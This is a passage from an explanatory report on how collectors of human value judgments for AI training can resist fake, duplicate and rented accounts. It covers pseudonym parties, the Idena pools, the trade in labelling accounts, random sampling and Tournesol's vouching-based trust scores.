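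A system that compares everyone's irises doesn't have this problem, but it needs a database of irises. Ford's alternative is to check everyone at events held at the same time, since nobody can be in two places at once. He calls these events pseudonym parties and first published the idea with Strauss in 2008.

People gather in a hall or a fenced-off area, and at a fixed time the organisers close the entrances. Everyone then leaves one by one, and an organiser scans a code on each person's phone. The organisers publish the list of codes, and anyone present can check that it has no more codes than the number of people they saw. Each code works as an anonymous pass until the next event. Nobody has to give a name, and people can wear masks. Ford also describes a private booth that prints one real pass and several worthless ones, so that someone under pressure to sell their pass could hand over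 a worthless one.

Events in different cities must close their doors at the same moment, which is hard across time zones because noon in one place is 3 a.m. in another. Ford suggests varying the time, or dividing the world into three regions and accepting that a few determined people near the borders will get two passes. Organisers might also invent an event and fake the video of it. To deter this, he proposes a lottery that secretly sends some participants to watch events elsewhere.

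Ford concludes that pseudonym parties are currently the only plausible way to meet all four of his goals: inclusion, equality, security and privacy. He is judging his own idea by standards he chose, which he acknowledges is unfair to the alternatives. Even a well-run event excludes people who are at work, in prison or unable to travel. Few people would go to this trouble for a single 20-minute survey. The idea makes more sense if many services accept the same pass, so that one afternoon covers a year of surveys and votes.

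Online events are easier to attend than in-person ones, but easier to cheat at. Idena, a blockchain project, has everyone solve puzzles called flips at the same time. This limits each person to one account only if solving the puzzles requires a human. An attacker with an AI model that can solve them could take part through a hundred accounts at once. Ford raised this worry in 2020, and AI has become far more capable since.

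He also found a weakness in schemes that assign accounts to small groups, whose members then confirm that they met. Such schemes have to forgive some absences. Suppose accounts meet in pairs and must attend half the time, and an attacker controls 10% of all accounts. To keep 100 fake accounts active, 50 need to attend each event on average. But about 10 will be paired with another of the attacker's accounts, and these pairs can confirm each other without hired helpers. So about 40 helpers are enough for 100 accounts. If each account brings in money, the attacker can spend the profit on more fakes, which will then be paired with one another more often.

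Larger groups slow this down. In groups of four, the chance that a fake account meets only other fakes falls from 10% to 0.1%. Pseudonym parties avoid the problem because each pass goes to a person who turned up, and there is no account to keep active between parties.

### The price of forgery

A phone check with a daily vote limit is hard to rank against a passport check that a bribed official can defeat. Porobov (2026), in *The Price of Forgery*, proposes comparing all such methods by what it costs to get a fake identity accepted. He argues that companies already estimate this cost, but mostly through private trial and error, so outsiders can't compare the results.

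Porobov's method measures the price of forgery by offering cheats money. In Upala, a system he is developing, an organiser sets up a pool of money for accounts that have passed a particular check. Any account holder can take a payment from the pool by permanently giving up the account. The organiser starts with a low offer and raises it in small steps. When many accounts are suddenly cashed in, the organiser records the current offer as the price of forgery, lowers the offer and starts again.

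The price depends on how many fake accounts an attacker can use:

price of forgery = c + (F + R) / n

Here c is the cost of each extra account, F is the setup cost of the attack, R is the profit the attacker wants and n is the number of fake accounts. In an invented example, suppose each account costs $4, setup costs $2,000 and the attacker only wants to break even, so R is zero. A survey pays $10 and an AI agent can complete it for $1, which leaves $9 per account.

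| Fake accounts | Price of each | Earnings from each | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $14 | $9 | Loses $1,000 |
| 400 | $9 | $9 | Breaks even |
| 2,000 | $5 | $9 | Gains $8,000 |

The same check would protect a survey with 200 places but not one with 2,000. It would also fail for two small surveys if the attacker could use the same accounts for both, because each of the 200 accounts would then earn $18 and the attacker would make a profit of $800. A collector therefore has to compare the price with what an account can earn over its lifetime, not with the payment for one survey.

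Porobov suggests that a project needs no further defence if forging an account costs more than the value at stake in it. This works for pay but can fail for influence. Reversing the 520–480 vote takes 41 fake accounts, which would cost $2,164 at the same prices, or about $53 each. One extra vote is worth nothing to the attacker because it doesn't change the result, but all 41 together are worth whatever somebody would pay to reverse it. That may be very little for a single question in a large dataset, but $2,164 could be a bargain for first place on a leaderboard that people bet on. Reversing a 52,000–48,000 vote would take 4,001 accounts and cost about $18,000.

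An auction can also produce the wrong price. An attacker who has found a cheap way past a check might ignore a small pool and save the method for something more valuable, which would make the check look stronger than it is. Porobov therefore proposes varying the size of the pool as well as the offer. The people who cash in could be real contributors who would rather have $20 than keep their accounts. Porobov accepts this because he wants the price to include the cost of bribing or hiring real people as well as inventing fake ones.

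He estimates that faking a person who passes three independent checks costs roughly the sum of what it costs to forge each one, since an attacker would have to forge all three. That is reasonable if the attacker is inventing people, but an attacker who hires a real person with a phone, a passport and eyes that can be scanned can pass all three checks for a single fee.

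## Why can a verified account still not be an independent voice?

Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other, but not who decides what the account does. The owner can sell the password, rent the account out, or keep it and use it as an employer directs. The most detailed evidence of how this happens comes from Idena, the blockchain project whose users all solve puzzles at the same time. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, covers the project from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022.

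### People who passed the test for somebody else

Idena aimed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal reward. Every one to three weeks, all users had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed the same photographs in two orders, only one of which made a coherent story. Users who kept missing or failing these sessions lost their accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that no bots got through in this period, and estimate from anecdotes that an unusually quick person could run two accounts, or very rarely three.

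Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each account's earnings, and anyone with the account's private key could withdraw them by closing the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take a buyer's payment and then empty the account, so buyers had good reason not to pay much.

Idena had largely dealt with fake accounts and with sales of real ones, but anyone who wanted more than one share of the rewards could still hire people to keep passing the test.

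The first clue was in Idena's public payment records. Groups of accounts were sending their earnings to the same address at the same moment, and the money went on to currency exchanges and never came back. This suggested that a program held the private keys to all the accounts in a group. Altered copies of Idena's software also appeared, and these hid the key from the person solving the puzzles. In December 2020, a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people, who received local currency for solving puzzles or finding others to do it.

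Nobody could count the pools yet, because each account seemed to run on its own computer. In March 2021, Idena gave operators a reason to disclose their pools by letting accounts openly join one and share a computer. This was cheaper, but the whole pool would have only one vote. Operators also no longer needed anyone's private key to run a pool.

Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. They looked for signs that the operators held the keys anyway, such as several accounts joining or closing at the same moment, or handing over money they had earned before they joined. With minor exceptions, every pool showed all the signs. The researchers counted pools that sent money to one another as a single business, which left 23 separate businesses.

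By May 2022, those 23 made up less than 0.6% of the separate entities in the network but controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Three of them (one Russian, one Indonesian and one of unknown origin) controlled about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards. The true concentration may have been higher, because the researchers did not examine another 84 pools, which held about a fifth of all accounts.

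The evidence that operators controlled these accounts is strong, but it is harder to know what the participants understood. A group of friends who trusted one member to handle everything would leave the same payment records as a boss who told the workers nothing. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that most participants in the large pools were "puppets" who didn't know what their accounts were worth. Operators with about 14% of all accounts admitted to paying people, and an Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part. The researchers also point out that no participants complained publicly about their operators, but people content with a small cash payment would have had no reason to complain.

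Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens. The findings are embarrassing for the project but also support the redesign it adopted in May 2022.

### Why running a pool paid

From January 2020 to May 2022, an account earned a median of $14 per session for about 15 minutes of work. The researchers put the median wage at $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. At those rates, an operator would pay someone 55 cents or 18 cents for the 15 minutes and keep the rest of the $14. What operators actually paid is unknown, and few people would turn up on time for 18 cents, but even an operator who paid ten times the local wage would have kept most of the money.

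The rule change in March 2021 made large pools more profitable still. Ohlhaver and colleagues write an operator's profit per session as follows:

before: profit = a × (c + m − t − n)

after: profit = a × (c + m − t) − n

Here a is the number of accounts, c is what each earns from the puzzles, m is what it earns for helping to run the network, t is the cost of the participant's time and n is the cost of running a computer. In an invented example, c and m add up to $14, t is $2 and n is $3. Under the old rule, a pool of 500 accounts makes $4,500, or $9 per account. Under the new rule, it makes $5,997, or almost $12 per account, while someone working alone still makes $9.

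Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%. The table shows how accounts, rewards and votes were divided at the end of that period.

| May 2022 | Accounts | Rewards | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any pool | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In small pools (up to about 15 accounts) | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| In larger pools | 61% | 70% | 2% |

Idena gave each pool a single vote, which protected its decisions even while the pools took most of its rewards. This worked because the operators cared more about money than votes, so lower costs were enough to persuade them to declare their pools. Someone who wanted to influence the result would have kept the accounts separate.

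### From fake accounts to collusion

Hiring 500 real people gives one party the same extra influence as opening 500 fake accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore argue that a system has to match each account to a human and also find out whether those humans decide for themselves. This means dealing with collusion, in which people coordinate to gain influence or money.

They also argue that blocking one kind of cheating can push people towards another. In 2023, sellers on Chinese websites were reportedly offering verified World ID accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, allegedly for $30 at one point. Idena discouraged such sales by locking earnings, and operators hired people instead. Similarly, some voting systems stop voters from proving how they voted, so a buyer can't know whether they voted as agreed. This protection fails if the buyer holds the voter's private key and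 casts the vote.

Unlike a duplicate account, collusion is hard to define. Families, churches and trade unions all coordinate, and most of them aren't cheating anyone. Ohlhaver and colleagues think that eliminating coordination would require total surveillance. They would rather limit its effects by giving more weight to proposals that win support from people who usually disagree.

This would reduce the influence of a pool whose accounts all voted the same way. But members of a small religious community may also know one another and answer alike, and their sincere judgments would lose weight too. The researchers only sketch the idea and don't test it on Idena's data.

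### The market in AI-training accounts

Companies that supply human labelling to AI developers also verify their contributors, but people trade these contributors' accounts too. In 2025, Business Insider reported on a shadow market in accounts for Outlier, Mercor and Surge AI. It found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, according to extracts in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters raised the matter. Internal documents showed that Scale AI, which runs Outlier, had struggled for years with duplicate accounts and disguised locations.

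The number of groups is a poor measure of how many accounts change hands, because some sellers are swindlers. AlgorithmWatch reporters used a false Spanish identity to try to buy an Outlier account. They paid $70, then another $30 for software that would supposedly prevent detection. The seller asked for $50 more and never handed over the account.

The reporters learned more by offering their own details. A man with a Kenyan phone number began opening an Outlier account in the false Spanish name. To appear to be in Spain, he used a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through a home connection. Outlier can recognise and block common VPNs, which also disguise a user's location, but traffic from a residential proxy looks like an ordinary home user's. The reporters stopped when Outlier texted a code to their Spanish number and asked for photo ID, so the experiment doesn't show whether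 the account would have passed the identity check. But the plan was for a real resident of Spain to pass it, and the man said he prepared ten accounts a day for work.

The trade exists largely because Outlier pays people in richer countries more for similar work. When the reporters posed as a Romanian account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to whoever did the work, six people from Kenya were interested. One said a Canadian owner already paid 50%. At the $35 an hour one seller advertised, a 40% share would give the worker $14 an hour and leave $21 for the owner, who does none of the work.

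Another Kenyan, who managed a team, said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He didn't know how the company had spotted them, but he was sure it wasn't through the proxies. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" and fraud detection.

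Leib Litman, a psychologist who co-founded the survey company CloudResearch, found that many survey respondents that researchers had taken for bots were people in other countries working for pay. Bot checks are of little use against them because they are human. CloudResearch sells tools for screening participants, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

### What happens to the value judgments

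Suppose a collector has 100 accounts registered in Italy, but people in Kenya are using 30 of them. If 40% of the Italians and 80% of the Kenyans prefer answer A, the collector will record 52% support and conclude that most Italians prefer A. The collector may also have no accounts registered in Kenya, where Outlier's sister company Remotasks shut down in March 2024. Kenyan opinions would then influence the model only under Italy's name. If the collector gives Italian accounts extra weight to make up for their small number, the error grows.

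A Kenyan worker pretending to be Italian might also try to answer as an Italian would, especially if a wrong answer could expose them. The answer would then be a guess about Italian values and would not describe the values of either country.

A manager with many accounts could also change a close vote. If the team leader's 40 accounts all voted for the losing side, they would turn a 520–480 result into a tie. He was looking for paid work and probably had no interest in the outcome. But a manager might tell a team which answers tend to pass review, which would make the team's judgments more alike even if nobody meant to influence the model.

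Statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost when answers come in groups:

effective number of people = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of accounts, m is the number in each team, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the answers within a team are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). With 1,000 accounts in teams of 40 and a ρ of just 0.1, the accounts provide as much information as 204 independent people, and the margin of error rises from about 3 percentage points to 7. If all the members of each team give the same answer, the 1,000 accounts provide only as much information as 25 independent people.

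Judgments from a shared account can still be sound. AlgorithmWatch notes that family members sometimes take turns on one account, and that some delivery riders lend theirs for free to friends who can't legally work.

| Who uses the account | Whose judgment is it? | What is wrong with the record? |
|---|---|---|
| A family taking turns | Each member's own | Several people appear as one |
| A worker abroad who answers honestly | The worker's own | The country and background are wrong |
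| A team that follows a manager's instructions | The manager's | One opinion appears as many |
| The verified owner, whom someone pays to choose A | The buyer's | Nothing, except that the answer isn't sincere |

A wrong record matters more for some questions than for others. If the collector only wants to know which of two explanations of photosynthesis is clearer, a Kenyan biology graduate using an Italian account may give excellent answers. The same person's judgment about how a chatbot should discuss the Italian state would be misleading if the collector reported it as an Italian's. Deleting everything from a rented account would remove honest judgments along with dishonest ones, so it is sometimes better to correct the country or leave it blank.

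### What the remedies cost honest workers

Repeated identity checks stop an owner from selling an account and disappearing, but the owner can still let someone else use it and return for each check, as Idena's participants did every few weeks. An Outlier account owner could scan their face whenever the company asked and leave the work to someone else. More frequent checks would make this less convenient, and the owner might demand a larger share of the earnings, but honest contributors would have to go through the same checks.

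People type and move a mouse differently, so monitoring how they work could reveal that an account has changed hands, but such monitoring can be very intrusive. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, with keystrokes and mouse movements recorded every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the recorded data could be turned into a video of a whole work session. Scale rejects the allegations of illegal surveillance.

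If few accounts are rented, many of the people that even an accurate detector flags will be innocent. Suppose 200 of 10,000 accounts are rented, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 180 rented accounts and 98 honest ones, so more than a third of the accounts it flagged would be honest. Travellers, people who share a computer and people who type differently after an injury would be especially likely to be wrongly flagged. A collector should let people appeal, and pay them for finished work while it investigates.

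Penalties can also fall on people who did good work. Ukoh (2026), in *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, writes that Nigerian workers had quietly bypassed Outlier's location limits for months before TikTok creators began posting instructions. When new accounts flooded in, Outlier demanded government ID, which froze thousands of accounts, including those of experienced workers. These workers had broken the location rules, but their judgments may still have been honest. To curb cheating, Scale has also barred people in some countries from certain projects. Such bans punish honest people in those countries and give anyone who still wants the work a reason to rent an account from abroad.

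Paying the same rate everywhere would remove much of that reason. A worker in Nairobi who could earn $35 an hour through their own account would have little to gain from splitting the same $35 with a Canadian. This is the only one of these remedies that makes most workers better off, but it would cost more unless the collector cut pay in richer countries.

Idena complicates this argument because it offered the same reward everywhere and still attracted operators in low-wage countries. Equal pay seems to have failed there because the operators collected the rewards and many participants probably didn't know how large they were. It is more likely to work if the people doing the work receive the money directly and know the full rate. Telling them may not be enough, since Idena tried to alert participants by printing its web address across the puzzles and the pools kept growing. Equal pay also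 doesn't stop a buyer who wants influence from paying more than the collector.

Collectors could also allow people to share accounts openly. Delivery companies have a similar black market in accounts. Fortune (2025) reported that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, had investigated Facebook groups that trade them. One post offered an Uber Eats account for rent for as little as $65. According to KEYT, a California news station, Deliveroo bans renting but lets its riders appoint substitutes, who must also pass an identity check. A collector of value judgments could do the same and give each substitute a separate pseudonym, with their own country and background. Families could then share the work without falsifying the record, and a worker in Kenya could appear as a Kenyan. People without papers would still be excluded, and a manager could still register 40 real substitutes and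 tell them all what to choose.

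## Does inviting a sample of people avoid the problem?

If a collector picks participants from a list of real people, opening more accounts doesn't improve anyone's chance of being invited. A manager who controls 40 accounts still appears only once on the electoral roll, like everyone else.

Collectors recruit contributors in three main ways. They can invite people at random, using a population register or a list of addresses. They can buy a sample from a commercial panel, whose members have signed up to take surveys, and set quotas so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and sex. Or they can issue an open call and accept whoever answers.

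### What 20 fake accounts can achieve

Suppose an open call attracts 480 honest people, who prefer answer A to answer B by 249 to 231. Someone then votes for B from 20 fake accounts, and B wins by 251 to 249.

If the collector instead draws 500 names from a city's register of a million adults, the 20 accounts get no seats because they aren't on the register. The person behind them has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being invited, and would then get only one vote. A commercial panel falls in between. If the 20 accounts are among a panel's 100,000 members and the collector picks 500 members at random, the chance that at least one of the accounts gets in is about 1 in 10.

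| Recruitment for 500 seats | Seats that 20 fake accounts can expect | Fakes needed to win 20 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | 20 | 20 |
| Panel of 100,000 members | 0.1 | About 4,200 accounts |
| Register of 1 million adults | 0 | About 41,700 false entries |

These figures assume that everyone accepts the invitation. On a real panel an attacker can do better, because fake accounts can accept every invitation while most honest members ignore theirs. Fake accounts can also claim to belong to whichever age group or region the collector is short of.

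### Random selection by post

The United States has no national population register, so pollsters sample addresses. Pew Research Center writes to random households on a postal service list that covers an estimated 90–98% of the population, and invites the adult with the next birthday to join a panel (*The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 2026). The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) used a similar panel from the polling company Ipsos, which gives households without internet a device and a free connection.

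Most people who are invited don't take part. About 12% of the people Pew contacts answer its recruitment survey, and 74% of those it then invites to join its panel agree. By June 2026, 40% of those who had agreed were still active, and 86% of the members Pew picked for that month's survey completed it. Multiplying the four percentages gives a response rate of about 3%.

Pew paid each of the 3,488 respondents between $5 and $20, with more for hard-to-reach groups. It removed only two people for poor quality, after checking for patterns such as leaving most questions blank or always choosing the first option. That is a far smaller share than the 6–41% of participants who failed one set of tests on online platforms, but Pew's checks aren't equivalent to those tests. They would catch a careless person but probably not a competent AI agent.

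Low acceptance makes an attack easier. If 3% of honest people accept and the attacker accepts every invitation sent to a false entry, the attacker needs only about 1,250 false entries on the city's register to win 20 seats, rather than 41,700. That is still much harder than opening 20 accounts, because someone has to collect the post for each entry. An attacker could also try to buy votes from real invitees, but would first have to find the roughly 1 in 60 adults who received a letter.

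### How AI developers have recruited people

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited 1,002 US adults for their 2023 exercise with help from PureSpectrum, a commercial survey company. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the sample was representative in age, gender, income and geography, but that the researchers couldn't balance it by race because they depended on the company's data.

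The researchers had received a lot of spam in pilots, so they asked people what they had recently discussed with friends and what they had recently read about in the news. They admitted only those who chose generative AI both times. This probably kept out many people who clicked at random, but someone who followed AI news and had ten accounts could have passed ten times. The screening also made the sample less typical. They cite a poll in which 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but presumably far fewer had both read about it and discussed it with friends.

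Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing or merging the rest. The researchers still counted the votes of people whose statements they had removed or merged. The paper doesn't describe a search for duplicate participants. The two opinion groups it reports have 708 and 386 members, which together is 92 more than the 1,002 participants. The extra people may have started voting without finishing.

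The researchers chose statements by "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the levels of agreement in the two groups:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Because a statement needs support from both groups, a block of fake accounts on one side can't easily get one in, but it can more easily keep one out. Suppose 637 of the 708 people in the larger group and 328 of the 386 in the smaller group agree with a statement. Its score is 0.76, so it gets in. If 23 fake accounts join the smaller group and disagree, the score falls just below the cut-off, although 88% of the honest participants support the statement.

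Anthropic trained one research model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The first showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and human testers found the two about equally helpful. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which it calls the "final authority" on how Claude should behave and uses at various stages of training.

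OpenAI recruited its roughly 1,000 participants in 2025 through an online platform. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to read English, which OpenAI acknowledges biased the selection. Participants received $60 for a first session with five prompts, then $30 for each of up to 15 more, plus a $90 bonus for finishing all 15 within a week. A participant could therefore earn $600 for seven or eight hours of work, and someone running ten accounts could earn $6,000.

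With that much money available, duplicate accounts were an obvious risk. OpenAI doesn't mention searching for them in its description of the exercise, though the recruitment platform may have done its own checks. Participants took a quiz on writing good criteria, but it was meant to teach them, and wrong answers carried no penalty. Hitzig and colleagues describe a later cleaning that removed poor criteria and prompts, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

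In a follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new people from 31 countries. Scores based on the original criteria predicted the newcomers' choices about as well as the original participants' choices. This provides some reassurance, because if fake participants had written many of the criteria, the scores should have worked less well for the newcomers, unless the newcomers included similar fakes.

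In OpenAI's exercise, researchers and AI models turned participants' rankings and comments into proposals for the company's rules, and OpenAI decided which to adopt through an internal review. This makes it harder for fake participants to change a rule than if participants voted on the rules directly, but it also lets the company reject what real participants want. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

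The newest large exercise is the Anthropic Public Record, a survey that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people from its online panel in November and December 2025, with quotas in each state for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. The published method doesn't describe removing fake or duplicate respondents, though YouGov may have its own procedures. Anthropic connects the results to its policy proposals, such as mandatory safety testing for the most advanced models, but doesn't report using the results in training.

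A sample of this size has a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but that covers only the error from random sampling. If 2% of respondents were fake and all gave the same answer, a true figure of 50% would be measured as 51%. Surveying more people from the same panel wouldn't correct this.

Anthropic also tried something closer to an open call. *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how the company spent a week in December 2025 inviting Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer, and heard from people in 159 countries. Losing jobs and becoming mentally dependent on AI were among the top fears in both exercises. But the survey shows why it is risky to hear only from users. Job losses worried 54% of people who use AI at work every day, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all.

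The Collective Intelligence Project now runs Global Dialogues, which puts questions to people from more than 70 countries every two months. Agnew, the project's research director, describes using the answers as "ground truth" for testing AI models. Any bias in who takes part then biases the standard the project uses to judge those models.

### The few who accept

Honest people can distort a sample by declining to take part. Suppose a population is evenly split over whether chatbots should give moral advice, and 3.3% of supporters accept an invitation compared with 2.7% of opponents. The sample will show 55% support. In an open call with 500 honest, evenly divided participants, 56 fake accounts all expressing support would produce the same result.

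When some groups respond less often than others, pollsters try to correct for it by giving more weight to the members who do respond. Pew adjusts for age, education, religion, party, internet use and volunteering. Weighting works if the people who accept an invitation think like those in the same group who refuse, which may not be true of opinions about AI. According to OpenAI, some teams it funded to experiment with public input found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

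Balancing a sample on familiar traits doesn't necessarily balance it on the relevant opinion. Micha (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, compared ways of choosing members for assemblies on climate policy. Panels balanced on demographics, and even on political alignment, matched the pool's level of concern about climate change no better than simple random draws. A collector of value judgments about AI could therefore ask people about their attitude to AI before selecting them, and use the answers to balance the sample. To set the right balance, the collector would need a good estimate of the whole population's attitudes, perhaps from a postal survey like Pew's.

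Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lot to discuss a question and make recommendations. When they meet in person, it is almost impossible for one person to take part under several identities, and hard for anyone to have a chatbot speak for them. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

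An assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland took four full days. The EPFL AI Center says its panel was as diverse and representative as these practical constraints allowed. People who work at weekends or look after small children will find it harder to attend such events than to fill in a survey. In a group of 40, each person has 2.5% of the votes, so a few unusual members can noticeably affect the result.

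Random selection also can't ensure the answers are sincere. Someone who receives a survey by post can copy answers from a chatbot, hand the survey to a relative or misreport their views. But each of these affects only one place in the sample, and the person can't gain more places by repeating it.

### What a lottery shuts out

Inviting a sample of people leaves out some of those a collector would most like to hear from. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 61% chance of including nobody with a medical condition that affects 1 person in 2,000, even if the question is how a chatbot should talk to those patients. The volunteers who wrote every Zulu and Sindhi example for the Aya dataset came forward themselves. A collector could draw a separate sample of patients or Zulu speakers, but only with a reliable list of them.

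A lottery also can't give anyone a lasting say. If a company drew 1,000 US adults at random every month, the average adult would wait more than 20,000 years for a turn. Such a wait may be acceptable in an opinion poll, where people with similar views can stand in for those who aren't chosen. It is less satisfying for someone who uses a chatbot every day and has found a serious fault in how it handles, for example, questions about disability.

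Collectors could combine methods by letting anyone propose a principle or point out a difficult case, then asking a random sample of people to vote on the proposals. Fake accounts gain little at the proposal stage if the collector merges duplicates, because a good suggestion is equally useful whether one account or twenty submit it. Numbers matter at the voting stage, but extra accounts don't give anyone extra places in the sample.

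An attacker could still bury the useful proposals under thousands of bad ones, so moderators have to sort through them, which gives the moderators considerable power. In the 2023 exercise, for example, the researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. A project can at least publish the proposals it rejects, as OpenAssistant did with suspected spam.

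## How do vouching and reputation limit the influence of fake accounts?

A project open to everyone can't draw its contributors from a register, but it can limit how much a doubtful account counts. It gives each account a trust score, an estimate of whether a distinct, honest person is behind it. The score helps set the account's voting weight, which is how much its judgments count in the combined result.

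The volunteer project Tournesol works this way. Its users pick two YouTube videos and report which one they would recommend more widely. The project turns these comparisons into scores meant to guide recommendation algorithms. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring software, which Tournesol has used since September 2023.

### Trusted addresses and vouches

On Tournesol, a user who confirms an email address at a trusted domain starts with a trust score of 1. Hoang and colleagues explained in 2021 that Tournesol trusts a domain if anyone is unlikely to be able to create many fake accounts with it. Trusted domains include those of the World Health Organization and the Swiss university EPFL. Gmail isn't trusted because anyone can open several addresses there, and personal websites aren't trusted because the owner or a hacker could create any number of addresses.

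Tournesol relies on EPFL's email system, which wasn't designed to protect a video-rating site. Douceur warned about this kind of reliance. If EPFL started giving an address to everyone who signed up for an online course, Tournesol's protection against fake accounts would weaken even if Tournesol changed nothing.

Users without a trusted address start at 0 and depend on vouches. A user who vouches for an account asserts that a human uses it and uses no other account on the platform. Vouching doesn't require sharing that person's taste in videos.

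The software calculates the trust score of an account v as follows:

trust(v) = min(1, e(v) + β × Σ [ trust(u) / (5 + n(u)) ])

Here e(v) is 1 if v has a trusted email address and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every user u who has vouched for v, and n(u) is the number of accounts that u has vouched for. Tournesol sets β at 0.8, so trust decreases with each step away from a trusted address. Because the scores depend on one another, the software repeats the calculation until they stabilize.

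The 5 is meant to keep people willing to vouch. Without it, a fully trusted user's only vouch would be worth 0.8, and vouching for a second person would cut the first person's share to 0.4. Tournesol therefore treats every user as also giving an imaginary "sink" the equivalent of five vouches. A fully trusted user's only vouch is then worth 0.8/6, or about 0.13, and a second vouch lowers it only to 0.11.

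Clipping the score at 1 stops popular users from becoming too powerful. If 20 fully trusted users each gave their only vouch to the same person, the vouches would add up to 2.67, but that person's trust score would still be 1.

### What a dishonest user can add

Suppose a fully trusted user vouches for 10 fake accounts that nobody else has vouched for. Each fake account gets 0.8/15, or about 0.053, for a total of about 0.53. The fake accounts can gain more by vouching for one another.

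| Fake accounts | Total trust if only the user vouches | Total trust if the fakes also vouch for one another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 3.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 3.90 |

Hoang and colleagues prove that the total has a ceiling:

trust added by u's vouches ≤ β / (1 − β) × trust(u)

In this formula, trust(u) is the score u would have without vouching for anyone. With β at 0.8, the ceiling for a fully trusted user is 4, because the user can pass on at most 0.8, the accounts that receive it can pass on at most 80% of that, and so on, for a total of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4.

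The ceiling also limits the damage from honest mistakes. If a fully trusted user gives their only vouch to a fake account, that account and all the others it supports can have a combined trust of at most 0.67.

In the networks Douceur described, three dishonest members could admit an unlimited number of fake accounts. They could do the same on Tournesol, but the fakes' combined trust would be at most 12. This protection still depends on most trusted users being honest. Ten dishonest users with trusted addresses could build up nearly as much weight, counting their own votes, as 50 honest users.

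### The cap on untrusted accounts

If trust were all that mattered, someone with a Gmail address and no vouches would have no say at all. Tournesol's users wanted such people to count, so the software gives everyone who rates a video a minimum voting weight. It sets this minimum separately for each video, so that the extra weight it hands out stays within a limit:

maximum extra weight = 2 + 0.1 × trusted weight

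The trusted weight is the sum of the trust scores of everyone who has rated the video. If it is 50, untrusted accounts together can add at most 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 7.

| Untrusted accounts rating the video | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 70 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 7,000 | 0.001 | 7 |

An attacker therefore can't raise the total above 7 by opening more accounts, but can still use them to take weight from honest newcomers. If 70 honest newcomers have rated the video, they share the 7 units. If the attacker adds 630 fake accounts, the newcomers' combined weight falls to 0.7 and the fake accounts get the other 6.3.

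The cap also grows with the number of trusted voters, so it wouldn't protect a close vote. Suppose a collector used these weights in the earlier 520–480 vote, and all 1,000 voters were fully trusted. Untrusted accounts could add a total weight of 102, but reversing the result would take only 41. A 730–270 result would be safe, because reversing it would take 461.

Private judgments, which Tournesol allows for users who might face retaliation, count for half as much as public ones. Outsiders can't audit them, and Hoang and colleagues consider them a possible route for attacks. Halving their weight is a compromise, because it also reduces the influence of the honest users who have the most to fear from retaliation.

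### Combining the scores

A low voting weight doesn't help much if the formula that combines people's scores lets one person move the result far. An average has this problem, because one person can report an enormous number. The median usually resists extreme reports, but if only one person has rated a video, the median is whatever that person reports. Many videos on Tournesol probably have very few raters, because its dataset has about 190,000 comparisons spread over more than 35,000 videos.

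Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, propose a median with a pull towards zero. It is the number z that minimises:

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − xᵤ|

Here xᵤ is the score from user u, and L is the most that one user can change the result. Tournesol sets L at 0.1. If one person gives a video a score of 1,000 and nobody else has rated it, the result is 0.1. Five such people could raise it to 0.5. When users have different weights, each user's limit is L times their weight, so untrusted accounts with a combined weight of 2 can move the score of an otherwise unrated video by at most 0.2. That is about 20 points on the −100 to 100 scale Tournesol shows users.

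The same limit applies to honest users, so the first few people to discover an excellent video can't raise its score very far.

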